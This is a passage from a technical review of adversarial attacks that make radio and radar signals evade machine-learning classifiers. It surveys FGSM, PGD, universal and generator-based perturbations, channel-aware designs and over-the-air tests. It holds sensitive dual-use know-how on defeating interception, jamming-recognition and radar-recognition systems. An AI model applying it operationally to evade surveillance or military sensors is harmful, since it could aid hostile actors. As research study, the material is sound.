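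These figures are for a one-step attack by a sender who has the eavesdropper's exact network, and a better algorithm would lower them. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems*, DelVecchio (2020) reports that a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous step's direction) brought the classifier to similar accuracy with about 10 dB less perturbation power than one-step FGSM. That comparison used direct access to the classifier and perturbations between −15 and 0 dB.

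### What imperfect reception does

Noise, frequency errors and timing errors can all help the eavesdropper. In one BPSK example at a PSR of −10 dB, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to restore the correct label on average. A QPSK example also became sensitive to noise but stayed mislabelled, and the 8PSK and QAM16 examples did not show the effect.

Even a small frequency error can weaken an attack. Flowers and colleagues trained a classifier to tolerate frequency errors of up to 1 per cent of the sample rate. An error of 0.1 per cent, the smallest they tried, raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 per cent at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. Its accuracy on clean signals hardly changed within the trained range. An error of 0.1 per cent turns the constellation by about a third of a degree per sample, or 46 degrees over 128 samples, so by the end of the recording much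 of the perturbation no longer points in the direction the attacker intended.

Timing has a larger effect. With a perturbation at −12 dB, starting the classifier's window four samples (half a symbol) late raised its accuracy by as much as 20 per cent. Shifts of more than eight samples, a full symbol, weakened the attack little further. A sender has to expect this loss, since eavesdroppers seldom start at exactly the right moment. Flowers and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could also defend against the attack by classifying several shifted views of the same signal. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation lost little of its effect when shifted, but Flowers and colleagues did not test it on their link.

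### A wrong label in the right family

FGSM often made the classifier confuse similar modulations. Flowers and colleagues fed single signals directly to the classifier and increased the perturbation. The BPSK signal changed label at a PSR of about −15 dB, but the network still placed it among the modulations with a constellation of fixed points, rather than the frequency-based or analogue ones. As the perturbation grew, the label moved to constellations with more points. The QAM16 signal changed label at about −30 dB, and at the highest strengths the network classified it as QAM64. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often errors cross from one family to another, but they suggest that an eavesdropper who needs only the family would lose less than the accuracy figures imply.

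Forcing the classifier to choose a particular label takes a much stronger perturbation. DelVecchio reports tests in which an attacker used the momentum method to disguise QPSK, and separately an AM broadcast, as each of the other modulations in turn. For most targets, the classifier's confidence in the chosen label did not reach 50 per cent until the perturbation was about as strong as the signal. A receiver could hardly recover a QPSK message at that level, even though the attacker had direct access, which is the easiest case.

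### Slowing the data down

In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) added forward error correction, which Flowers and colleagues had left out. The transmitter adds extra bits calculated from the message, and the receiver uses them to correct errors. Their standard set-up has a code rate of 2/3, meaning that every three transmitted bits carry two bits of message.

The attack runs 20 steps of PGD on the clean signal before it enters a simulated noisy channel. The perturbation has about 7 per cent of the signal's energy (a PSR of −11.5 dB). The transmitter adds it to the signal and scales the result down to its permitted power. The results below show how the share of signals that the eavesdropper's network recognised changed at an SNR of 20 dB. GFSK and CPFSK carry information in the frequency, and PAM4 has four constellation points in a line.

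| Modulation | Recognised without perturbation | Recognised with perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96% |
| 8PSK | 99% | 2% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 100% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 10% |
| QAM16 | 48% | 38% |
| QAM64 | 53% | 38% |

Average recognition fell from 87 to 33 per cent, but the fall varied widely between signals. The network still recognised CPFSK and BPSK. Hameed and colleagues explain this using plots of the perturbed signals, in which CPFSK keeps its shape and BPSK still looks unlike anything else in the set. BPSK is thus the easiest signal to keep readable but one of the harder ones to disguise, which is consistent with the strong perturbations that Flowers and colleagues needed for it. The two QAM rows are weak evidence about the attack, since the network recognised those signals only about half the time before it.

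Random noise of the same power as the perturbation hardly reduced recognition. The attack also had little effect below an SNR of about −5 dB, because channel noise masked it. Perturbations calculated on a surrogate network worked almost as well as the white-box version at medium SNR, but less well at high SNR. The surrogate had the same design as the eavesdropper's network but was trained separately and without channel noise.

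The receiver could still recover the message in most of the modulations. With error correction, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no bit errors at an SNR of 10 dB for any perturbation between −21 and −5.5 dB. QAM64 had many bit errors even at high SNR, and QAM16 had somewhat fewer.

To reduce this damage, Hameed and colleagues put the BER into the attack itself. If $L$ is the eavesdropper's loss, $e$ the intended receiver's BER, $\bar{x}$ the transmitted signal, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the noise at the receiver and the eavesdropper, the transmitter looks for the signal that maximises the average over many random noises of

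$$L(\bar{x}+z_2)-\lambda\,e(\bar{x}+z_1)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a bit error counts. The BER has no usable gradient, because it stays constant under small changes to the signal and then jumps when a bit flips. The program therefore estimates one by shifting all the samples in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, decoding both versions, comparing their errors, and averaging over 400 such pairs. A second version of the attack needs no $\lambda$ and instead removes from every PGD step the component that would change the BER.

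When $\lambda$ was large and the SNR was at least 12 dB, both versions fooled the eavesdropper about as often as the plain attack did and caused far fewer bit errors in QAM64. QAM64 still had many more errors than it had without a perturbation. The calculation is also heavy, and it processes a hundred blocks of signal together, so the transmitter must hold back its data until all hundred are ready.

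Lowering the code rate from 2/3 to 1/2 reduced the data the link carries by a quarter but removed the remaining errors at high SNR. QAM64 reached a measured BER of zero at SNRs of 16 dB and above. The eavesdropper's recognition accuracy also fell, presumably because a stronger code allows a wider choice of perturbations.

Switching to QPSK is simpler if the sender is free to choose the modulation. At a PSR of −11.5 dB, QPSK escaped recognition 93 per cent of the time with no change of code rate, though it carries only a third as many bits per symbol as QAM64. Lowering the code rate and switching to QPSK both slow transmission, so they suit short messages and slow links better than video.

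The eavesdropper can respond by training its network on a wider range of noise levels. The network in the table was trained on signals at only one SNR. When Hameed and colleagues trained it on 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest signals and gradually adding noisier ones, it recognised more than 60 per cent of the signals even against an idealised attacker who knew the exact noise at the eavesdropper. Part of the gain came from using about twenty times as much training data. The sender could reduce recognition again with a stronger perturbation, and the code rate of 1/2 kept the BER tolerable.

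The effect of these attacks on older classifiers, which use statistics chosen by experts, is less clear. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (2026) states that small perturbations have only a limited effect on them, and proposes disguising the signal as a modulation with more or fewer dots instead. But Hameed and colleagues tested a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) built on such statistics, and under attack it was usually less accurate than the neural network and about as accurate at some high SNRs. The two papers may concern different attacks, since Hameed's perturbations took the BER into account.

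### Training a network to make the perturbation

Attacks that ignore the message soon make it unreadable, and *Adversarial RFML*, Flowers's 2019 thesis, gives this as the reason for a new design. Instead of following a gradient for each signal, the transmitter uses a second neural network that has learned in advance to turn clean signals into evasive ones. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, set out a later version of its training loss:

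$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,[-\log(1-p)]+\beta\,(b\times d)+\gamma\,\frac{E_p}{E_s},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

The first term is large when the eavesdropper's network assigns a high confidence $p$ to the true modulation. In the second, $b$ is the BER and $d$ is the distance by which the perturbation moves the symbols. Their product avoids Hameed's laborious estimate because the gradient of the distance gives the direction of each correction and the BER sets its size. The third term is the PSR as a plain ratio. Training needs both the receiver's decoded bits and the eavesdropper's output, which are easy to obtain in a simulation. Each trained network handles one modulation.

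DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley added error correction to the training loop in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020). Their main example is the Hamming (7,4) code, which sends four message bits as seven and can correct any single wrong bit. For QPSK, they found that training with the code lowered the BER with little or no loss of evasion. In theory, the code starts to help an unperturbed QPSK link only at an SNR of about 9 dB.

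Part of the gain may come from where the errors fall. The receiver can correct one wrong bit in a group of seven but not two, so a network can learn to spread its errors across groups. DelVecchio tested this with a network whose filters span one block of a longer code, Hamming (12,8). The network did better on signals with that code than on signals with Hamming (7,4), mainly in evasion. A network without matched filters did equally well on both. Gains also appeared with a convolutional code, the type that Hameed and colleagues used, in which each transmitted bit depends on several consecutive message bits.

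In DelVecchio's simulations, a perturbing network trained against one eavesdropper also worked against others. When training put little weight on keeping the perturbation weak ($\gamma=0.1$), eavesdroppers with different training data, and even a different design, came within about one percentage point of the original eavesdropper's accuracy. With a weaker perturbation ($\gamma=0.7$), the eavesdropper with a different design recognised slightly more signals, but still far fewer than without an attack.

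### Staying inside the band

A perturbation that must not disrupt the intended receiver tends to shift to frequencies the receiver does not use. When DelVecchio and colleagues trained a network on the communication term alone, much of the perturbation's power ended up outside the signal's main band, where the receiver's filter removes it. An eavesdropper can also filter it out, or take the unusual spectrum as a sign that something is wrong. Filter tests by Wen and colleagues show how much such filtering can reduce evasion.

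DelVecchio and colleagues therefore replaced the power term with a comparison of the perturbation's spectrum with the original signal's. Using the average squared difference hardly changed the spectrum. The Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme differences, moved the perturbation well into the band but made the BER much worse. Raising the weight on communication from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the BER again, but the eavesdropper then recognised more of the signals.

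DelVecchio's thesis describes a simpler remedy. A transmitter first chooses a dot for each symbol and then smooths the sequence of dots into a waveform, which keeps the signal in its band. If the network perturbs the dots before the smoothing, the perturbation stays in the band too. For QPSK, both the BER and the evasion were only slightly worse than when the perturbation was added to the finished waveform. This is a little surprising, because perturbing the dots lets the network alter only one value per symbol instead of eight.

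All of these senders transmit to an ordinary receiver that does not correct for the perturbation. Other methods require the receiver to cooperate. In *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020), the transmitter passes its whole signal through a filter designed to mislead the classifier, and the receiver applies the inverse filter to recover the original. Another method, which DelVecchio calls modulation obfuscation, makes every signal resemble the densest constellation that the receiver supports. Both ends must then share the rule for undoing the change, and a small, cheap radio may lack the computing power for it.

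The results in this section so far come from simulated channels, but other groups have tested the idea on hardware. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022), for example, report in *Low-Interception Waveform* that a classifier's accuracy fell to about 15 per cent in such a test.

### Radar pulses

A radar that alters its pulse must still be able to measure targets from the echoes, though no distant receiver has to decode a message. It compares the returning echoes with a stored copy of the pulse, a process called matched filtering. The radar slides the copy along the received samples, multiplies the two at every position and adds up the products. The sum peaks where an echo lines up with the copy. The delay of the peak gives the target's distance, and a shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the speed at which the target approaches or recedes.

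The usual measure of a pulse $s(t)$ for this purpose is its ambiguity function, which gives the output of the matched filter when the echo differs from the copy by a delay $\tau$ and a frequency shift $F$:

$$A(\tau,F)=\int s(t)\,s^*(t-\tau)\,e^{j2\pi Ft}\,dt$$

The star means that the sign of Q is reversed. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* (2024) describes the ideal shape of the ambiguity function as a thumbtack, a single narrow spike with little around it. A broad spike blurs the distance or the speed, and extra spikes look like targets that are not there. The paper trains a network to produce pulses that resemble the background radio noise and also have a good ambiguity function. These pulses are meant to avoid detection, but a good ambiguity function would also suit a radar designed to avoid recognition.

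Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied the recognition of radar signals in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*. Many systems identify a radar by turning its pulse into a picture and giving that to an image-recognition network. The picture shows time on one axis, frequency on the other and strength as colour. An attacker can perturb the picture with standard image methods, but a radar transmits a waveform, and the changed picture does not determine which waveform to transmit.

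The picture comes from a short-time Fourier transform, which measures the frequencies present in successive short stretches of the signal. For each time and frequency, the transform gives a complex number with a real part $R$ and an imaginary part $M$. The picture shows only the magnitude $\sqrt{R^2+M^2}$, as a colour, and leaves out the phase. Many pairs of $R$ and $M$ have the same magnitude, so the pair can't be recovered from the colour.

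The 2023 method avoids the problem by never perturbing the picture itself. It works as follows:

1. Transform the pulse and store $R$ and $M$ for every time and frequency.
2. Calculate the coloured picture from them and run the classifier.
3. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the colours and the magnitudes to $R$ and $M$.
4. Change $R$ and $M$ slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat from step 2.
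5. Apply the inverse transform to the final $R$ and $M$, which gives a waveform.

Neighbouring stretches of signal normally overlap, so their values depend on each other, and an arbitrary change to $R$ and $M$ may not match any real waveform exactly. The inverse transform then gives only an approximation, and a receiver that makes a new picture from it will get one slightly different from the picture that fooled the classifier. This may be one reason why the method sometimes failed even against the network for which the attacker had calculated the perturbation. In those tests, its success rate was 100 per cent for three of the five networks, 90 per cent for another and 80 per cent for the last.

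Ma, Zhu and colleagues also tested the altered signals on four smaller networks that had not been used to calculate the alterations. Success rates ranged from 20 to 67 per cent and averaged about 59 per cent, with many at or just below 67. The experiment used only three kinds of pulse, which either swept steadily through a range of frequencies, hopped between frequencies in a fixed order, or flipped phase in a fixed pattern. If the three were equally common, a classifier that gave every pulse the same label would be wrong 67 per cent of the time. The attack therefore often reduced an unfamiliar network's accuracy to about the level of guessing. This is a strong effect, but with only three labels it is hard to tell whether the networks were generally vulnerable or were just giving most signals the same label.

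The pulses were only simulated, at SNRs from −10 to 10 dB, and the paper lists the reliance on simulated data as an open problem. It measures the perturbation as a distance between images, which cannot be converted to a PSR, and it does not test whether the altered pulse can still be used to measure range.

The closest thing to such a test involves a jammer that records a radar's pulse and sends back copies, which appear to the radar as false targets. Some radars use a neural network to recognise this kind of jamming. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that perturbs the false echoes so that the network misclassifies the type of jamming. In simulation, the perturbed echoes kept their full peak after matched filtering. The background between the peaks rose, but too little, according to the paper, to stop the false targets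 from passing the radar's automatic alarm threshold.

A radar that altered its own pulse could store the altered pulse as the copy its matched filter uses, and so keep the full peak whatever the perturbation. But a raised background would hurt the radar more than it hurts a jammer, because the background around a strong echo can hide a weak echo from a small or distant target.

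## A second transmitter whose signal must cross a fading channel

A radio that perturbs its own signal damages the message it is trying to protect. In the "cover" arrangement, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, which leaves the message unaltered. The perturbation then reaches the eavesdropper by its own path, which weakens it and rotates its phase. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) calculates how this affects an attack and how an attacker might compensate. Despite the paper's title, the work involved no radio transmissions. All the channels in this section are simulated, though other groups have tested a second transmitter with real radios.

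### Two signals, two channels

If the radio sends samples $x_j$ and the second transmitter sends $\delta_j$, the receiver with the classifier gets

$$r_j=h_jx_j+g_j\delta_j+n_j$$

where $n_j$ is noise, $h_j$ is the channel from the radio and $g_j$ is the channel from the second transmitter. Both channels are complex numbers, which scale a sample's amplitude and rotate its phase. Kim and colleagues build the second one from three factors:

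$$g_j=\Big(\frac{d_0}{d}\Big)^{\gamma}\,\psi\,f_j$$

The first factor is path loss, the weakening of the signal with distance $d$, measured against a reference distance $d_0$. Here the exponent $\gamma$ is set to 2.7, and the receiver is at ten times the reference distance. The factor $\psi$ is shadowing, a random loss caused by obstacles such as buildings. The factor $f_j$ is Rayleigh fading, the random variation caused by many reflections of a signal reinforcing or cancelling each other at the antenna.

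A small example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose that, for one sample, the classifier's loss rises by 3 for every unit added to I and by 4 for every unit added to Q. The most harmful perturbation of amplitude 0.1 is then (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A channel that rotates the phase by an angle $\theta$ changes the pair to

$$I'=I\cos\theta-Q\sin\theta,\qquad Q'=Q\cos\theta+I\sin\theta$$

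After a 90-degree rotation, the perturbation arrives as (−0.08, 0.06). Its two components change the loss by −0.24 and +0.24, so the loss stays the same. After a 180-degree rotation, it arrives as (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers the loss by 0.5, so the classifier becomes more confident in the right label. The perturbation has the same power in all three cases.

If each of 128 samples undergoes its own random rotation, most of the effects cancel, as they do with noise, and the total is typically about a sixteenth of what the attacker planned. Kim and colleagues got simulation results consistent with this when they attacked VT-CNN2 with signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, the same network and data that Sadeghi and Larsson had used. When they sent Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation through the fading channel without adjusting it, a weak perturbation left the accuracy close to its level without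 an attack.

The fading in the simulated channel, unusually, changes from one sample to the next. A 128-sample recording may last only 64 microseconds, and the path between two slow-moving radios hardly changes in that time. A real channel would more likely rotate all 128 samples by nearly the same angle, which could still ruin the attack but might leave it intact. Real reflections can also arrive late enough to mix neighbouring samples, an effect the simulation omits because it represents the channel with one number per sample.

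### Aiming through a known channel

The first remedy assumes that the attacker knows the channel exactly, and also knows the classifier and the signal that reaches the classifier. Let $u_j$ be the perturbation that would work best at the classifier's input. The attacker could send $u_j/g_j$, which the channel would turn back into $u_j$. This method, called channel inversion, wastes power because it gives the largest boost to the samples that the channel weakens most.

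Suppose two samples matter equally to the classifier, their channel gains are 1 and 0.1, and the total transmit power is 1. Inversion puts 99 per cent of the power into the sample with the lower gain, and both samples arrive with an amplitude of about 0.1. The attacker does better to send $g_j^*u_j$, where the star reverses the sign of the channel's rotation. This still cancels the rotation but puts 99 per cent of the power into the sample with the higher gain, which arrives with an amplitude of about 1. The combined effect on the loss is about five times as large as with inversion.

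Kim and colleagues call the second design the maximum received perturbation power attack. They also tried a compromise, and one formula covers all three:

$$\delta_j\propto\frac{g_j^*u_j}{|g_j|^2+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is channel inversion, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the maximum-power design. In the simulations, the maximum-power design clearly beat inversion.

Like Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, these versions aim for whichever wrong label takes the least power to produce. An untargeted version, which takes repeated steps away from the right label and transmits their sum, was more effective at most power levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its being freer to choose its direction, since a targeted attack has only ten to pick from.

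### What the attacker can do without

An attacker is unlikely to know the channel, the signal and the classifier at once. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) removed these kinds of knowledge one at a time and found that the attack weakened most without knowledge of the channel. An attacker who knew the exact channel but had only 40 earlier signals could calculate a universal perturbation that was more effective than an attack based on the current signal and only the statistics of the channel. At high power, it was even more effective than channel inversion, which uses both the exact signal and the exact channel.

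To use the statistics, the attacker draws many random channels from the known distribution, calculates a perturbation for each, and takes the first principal component of these perturbations, as Sadeghi and Larsson did for many signals. If the channel is equally likely to rotate the phase by any angle, then for each channel that delivers a perturbation at a harmful angle, another equally likely channel delivers it at the opposite angle. The attacker therefore can't use the statistics to choose an angle. To work, the perturbation must cause errors at many different angles.

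The attacker also needs accurate channel statistics. In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal repeated the maximum-power attack with an attacker who knew the distribution of the fading and shadowing but guessed a distance of 10 and a path-loss exponent of 2.7. The middle column below gives the power, on the paper's scale, that a fully informed attacker needed for the perturbation to arrive as strong as the noise. The last column, calculated from the middle one, gives the approximate PSR at the receiver when the attacker always transmits at the power suited to a distance of 10.

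| True distance (reference distance = 1) | Power needed | PSR on arrival with the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | +18 dB |
| 4 | −7 dB | +1 dB |
| 10 | 4 dB | −10 dB |
| 64 | 26 dB | −32 dB |
| 100 | 30 dB | −36 dB |

At distances of 20 and 100, the attack failed to fool the classifier unless the attacker had planned for a perturbation stronger than the noise. At short distances it worked, but the perturbation was then stronger than the signal, which is jamming and easy to notice. A fully informed attacker succeeded at every distance if it had enough power, but it needed about 400 times as much power at a distance of 100 as at 10.

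In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues dealt with the unknown phase and the unknown signal together. They trained a second network, the generator, to turn a random number into a perturbation. During training, they rotated each perturbation by a random angle, the same for all its samples, before adding it to a signal, so the generator learned to produce perturbations that remain effective at many angles. The simulated channel had noise but no fading. These conditions are easier for the attacker than Kim's channel, though they may be more realistic for a short recording.

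Without a defence, the generator did about as well against VT-CNN2 as a single universal perturbation. Its advantage is that its perturbations vary, whereas a receiver can measure a fixed one from test signals whose content it knows and then subtract it. In tests with this defence and PSRs between −20 and −10 dB, the fixed perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69 to 67 per cent, while the generator lowered it to 23 per cent. The defence itself may cause part of that larger fall, because subtracting the wrong perturbation adds a second one to the signal. An eavesdropper would also find the defence hard to use, because the radios it monitors do not send it test signals.

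Bahramali and colleagues also trained the generator to make its perturbations look like ordinary noise. They used a third network as a detector to distinguish the two, and penalised the generator during training whenever the detector succeeded. This lowered the detector's score from 0.99 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing, and weakened the attack only slightly. Lowering the score to 0.53 weakened the attack much more. They ran this test at a PSR of −6 dB against a communication link whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks, so it does not show how much the disguise would weaken an attack on a modulation classifier.

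The attacker may also lack access to the target classifier, so Kim and colleagues calculated universal perturbations on a surrogate, assuming only limited knowledge of the channel. When the surrogate had the same design as the target but different training data, the attack did about as well as the statistics-only attack calculated on the target itself. When the surrogate had a different design, the attack at high power did only about as well as one that ignored the channel.

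*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) measures, in simulations with noise but no fading, how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the classifier. Without an attack, one of the paper's classifiers, a recurrent network, distinguished Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals with about 91 per cent accuracy. At a PSR of −12 dB, an FGSM attacker with full knowledge of the network cut this to 13 per cent. Accuracy was 20 per cent if the attacker knew the design but not the trained weights, about 35 per cent if the attacker did not know the number or the sizes of the layers, and 48 per cent if the surrogate was a different type of network. Guessing among three labels gives 33 per cent, so the classifier still did better than chance under the last attack.

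VT-CNN2 showed a larger gap under DeepFool. At an SNR of 16 dB, its accuracy was 17 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge and 63 per cent when the attacker used a recurrent surrogate, with PSRs of about −16 and −15 dB. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, and that boundary is in a different place in a surrogate of another type.

### One receiver, or several

A perturbation designed for one receiver reaches every other receiver through a different channel. If that channel is $k_j$, the perturbation arrives as $k_jg_j^*u_j$, and the rotations no longer cancel. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers and found that a perturbation designed for the first had no effect on the classifier at the second.

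This selectivity helps the friendly receiver only a little. The perturbation reaches it as something like noise rather than a calculated pattern, but noise of that power still causes bit errors. The selectivity is more useful to an eavesdropper with two receiving sites, who can compare the labels assigned at each.

To fool several receivers with one transmission, the attacker has to combine their needs. In the better of two broadcast designs, the perturbation is proportional to

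$$\sum_i w_i\,g_j^{(i)*}\,\nabla_j L_i$$

where $g^{(i)}$ is the channel to receiver $i$, $\nabla_j L_i$ is the gradient of that receiver's loss for the chosen wrong label at sample $j$, and $w_i$ is a weight. The transmitter sends this with its sign reversed, to make the wrong label more likely. This beat the alternative, which calculates a finished perturbation for each receiver and then adds them up, at every power level. Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics, and a receiver with a weaker channel needed a larger weight. The broadcast attack also needs the most information of all, since the attacker must know the channel, the classifier and the incoming signal at every site.

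Extra antennas help only if the attacker coordinates them. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) first divided a fixed total power among several independent attackers in different places, which worked no better than a single attacker. They then gave one attacker two antennas. Putting more power into the weaker channel worked worse than using one antenna, and putting more into the stronger channel worked about as well. Using the better antenna for the whole signal helped slightly. Switching to the better antenna at every sample helped much more, and the gain grew with the number of antennas.

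That result depends heavily on the simulated fading. Switching antennas at every sample helps because the better antenna can change from one sample to the next. If the channel held steady for 64 microseconds, the same antenna would be best throughout, and switching at every sample would help no more than the method that gained slightly.

### Arriving late, or only in part

Kim and colleagues assume that the perturbation lines up exactly with the signal. An attacker who calculates the perturbation from the signal can hardly achieve this, because by the time its transmitter has overheard 128 samples and calculated a gradient, those samples have already passed. The protected radio could share its message with the covering transmitter in advance, but the two signals would still have to arrive in sync at the eavesdropper's antenna.

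Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler measured how much misalignment weakens FGSM. On the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, each 512 samples long, a shift of one sample weakened the attack considerably, and larger shifts weakened it further, up to about 100 samples. On RML2016.10a, most of the weakening came within the first ten samples. At a PSR of about −16 dB, a larger shift left the attack no more effective than Gaussian noise of equal power. Stronger perturbations kept more of their effect. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation was much less affected by random shifts, so a second transmitter would probably have to give up tailoring the perturbation to each signal.

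Gaps in the perturbation weaken the attack less than bad timing does. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who listens to the start of each stretch of signal and transmits only during the rest. With fewer than 50 of the 512 samples missing, the attack lost little of its effect, and with 300 missing it still did more damage than equally strong noise. On the 128-sample signals, the effect fell roughly in proportion to the number of missing samples, as expected from the simple weighted sum, where each perturbed sample contributes separately. Misalignment and gaps were tested separately, and neither test included fading.

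The 512-sample results also come from an easy task. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches that start one sample apart, so neighbouring stretches are almost identical, and a network tested on one may have trained on its neighbour.

### A receiver that never transmits

To use any of the channel-aware designs, an attacker has to learn $g_j$. Ordinary radios do this in two ways. One end can send a known signal, which the other end measures and reports back. Or a transmitter can listen to the other radio and work out the channel from what it hears, because a radio path has the same effect in both directions on one frequency. Both methods require the receiver to transmit, but an interception receiver stays silent, and its operators also hide its location.

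Even an attacker that knew the location would learn little about the phase. At 2.4 GHz a radio wave is 12.5 centimetres long, so moving the antenna about 6 centimetres along the direct path turns a harmful phase rotation into the opposite one. Reflections complicate the pattern further. An attacker could use a map to estimate the distance and perhaps the path loss, which would help it choose a power level, but the results of Sinha and Soysal show that the attack quickly loses its effect as errors in those estimates grow.

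Rough knowledge of the channel may sometimes be enough for an attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulated an attack under fading, timing errors and mistaken channel estimates, and counted only the errors that the perturbation added to those caused by the channel. The perturbation added errors in all these conditions, though the channel often weakened it. The target was again a link built from neural networks, whose users suffer from any decoding error, whereas a radio that wants to escape recognition needs the eavesdropper's classifier to give a wrong label.

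The attacker could also avoid the problem by sending the signal and the perturbation from the same antenna. The channel then rotates both by the same angle, and because a modulation classifier has to handle rotated signals anyway, the perturbation should keep much of its effect. But this is self-protection again, and it brings back the bit errors that a second transmitter was supposed to prevent.

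An eavesdropper's silence also makes it harder to build a surrogate of its classifier. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, studied a radio that transmits only when its network labels a frequency as "noise", meaning that it found no signal there. An attacker listening to the same frequency can therefore infer the network's labels from whether the radio transmits. Even with these labels and a known channel to the target, the attack was much weaker when the attacker had trained its surrogate in a place where reception differed from the target's. An eavesdropper does not reveal its classifier's labels this way, and an attacker who does not know where the receiver is cannot choose a place with similar reception.

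## Tests with real radios in a room

A simulated channel includes only the effects programmed into it, so it cannot settle whether a perturbation survives real transmission. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller still described this as unclear in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019). The most detailed test on a modulation classifier since then is reported in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Sandler, Relich and colleagues at Intellisense Systems, a Californian company working under a US Navy contract, sent perturbed signals from one software-defined radio to another.

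They had in mind interception systems and reactive jammers, which transmit only when they recognise a target signal. Modulation is a useful trigger because, as Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller explain, many data packets open with a short BPSK section, and corrupting it destroys the whole packet. A jammer might ignore a radio whose BPSK it mistakes for another modulation.

### One perturbation for each modulation

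A radio can hardly calculate a new perturbation for every stretch of signal while it transmits. At ten million samples a second, the 1,024 samples that this classifier takes as input last about 0.1 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues needed about 35 milliseconds on a graphics card to calculate a perturbation for that many samples in 100 steps, about 340 times as long as the samples last. A universal perturbation is less effective but avoids this delay, because the radio only has to add stored numbers to its signal.

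As a compromise, Sandler and colleagues used class-specific universal perturbations, one for each modulation. The sender's modulation is known and seldom changes, so the sender only has to load the matching perturbation from memory. To calculate each perturbation, a program picks training signals at random, finds a change that would fool the network on each, and adds these changes to a running total. Whenever the total exceeds the energy limit, the program scales it down.

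On stored signals with an SNR above 25 dB, class-specific perturbations lowered accuracy more than a single universal one did. PGD, which tailors the perturbation to each signal, was the most effective attack except at the lowest powers, where the class-specific perturbations beat it. The PGD search must have missed better perturbations at those powers, since a tailored attack could always use the class-specific perturbation and do at least as well. Gaussian noise of equal strength and a shuffled version of the universal perturbation both had little effect.

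The design also had to allow for the unknown rotation that the channel adds. If the channel rotates the signal $x$ by an angle $\theta_1$ and the perturbation $r$ by $\theta_2$, the receiver gets

$$e^{j\theta_1}x+e^{j\theta_2}r=e^{j\theta_2}\big(e^{j(\theta_1-\theta_2)}x+r\big)$$

where multiplying by $e^{j\theta}$ rotates every sample by $\theta$. Sandler and colleagues had trained the classifier on randomly rotated signals, so it largely ignores the rotation outside the brackets. What remains is the difference between the two angles. The program therefore rotated each training signal by a random angle before working out its contribution, which prepares the perturbation for any difference.

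When one antenna sends both signal and perturbation, the two angles are equal, so random rotations should be unnecessary. The researchers still found them crucial for perturbations sent over a real channel. They do not explain why, but the network's tolerance of rotation was probably imperfect.

### From 4 feet to 16

The transmitter and receiver stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart and used a 10 MHz band at 5 GHz. The classifier was a ResNet trained on RadioML 2018.01A, a public set of simulated signals with 24 modulations. It labelled 82.5 per cent of signals correctly on average at SNRs above 10 dB. For the radio test, the team transmitted only the signals in the set that had an SNR above 25 dB.

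With the radios 4 feet apart, accuracy was lower after transmission than before, by 5.4 per cent on unperturbed signals and 3.7 per cent on perturbed ones. The attack therefore still worked after transmission, since accuracy on the perturbed signals would have risen if the channel had spoiled the perturbation. Sandler and colleagues attribute the small loss on both kinds of signal to training only on simulated data. Moving the radios further apart, and in one test blocking the direct line between them at 16 feet, changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

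However, the room was a mild test. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over the whole range, and quadrupling the distance in open space weakens a signal by 12 dB. Distance alone therefore accounts for the loss, and reflections and obstacles seem to have added little.

Reflections in a room also arrive almost together. At ten million samples a second, a radio wave travels 30 metres between samples, while a detour via a wall adds only a few metres, so the reflections hardly mix neighbouring samples. Between two stationary radios, the channel therefore rotates and weakens all 1,024 samples by nearly the same amount, which is the case the random rotations were meant to cover.

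### Whether the message survives

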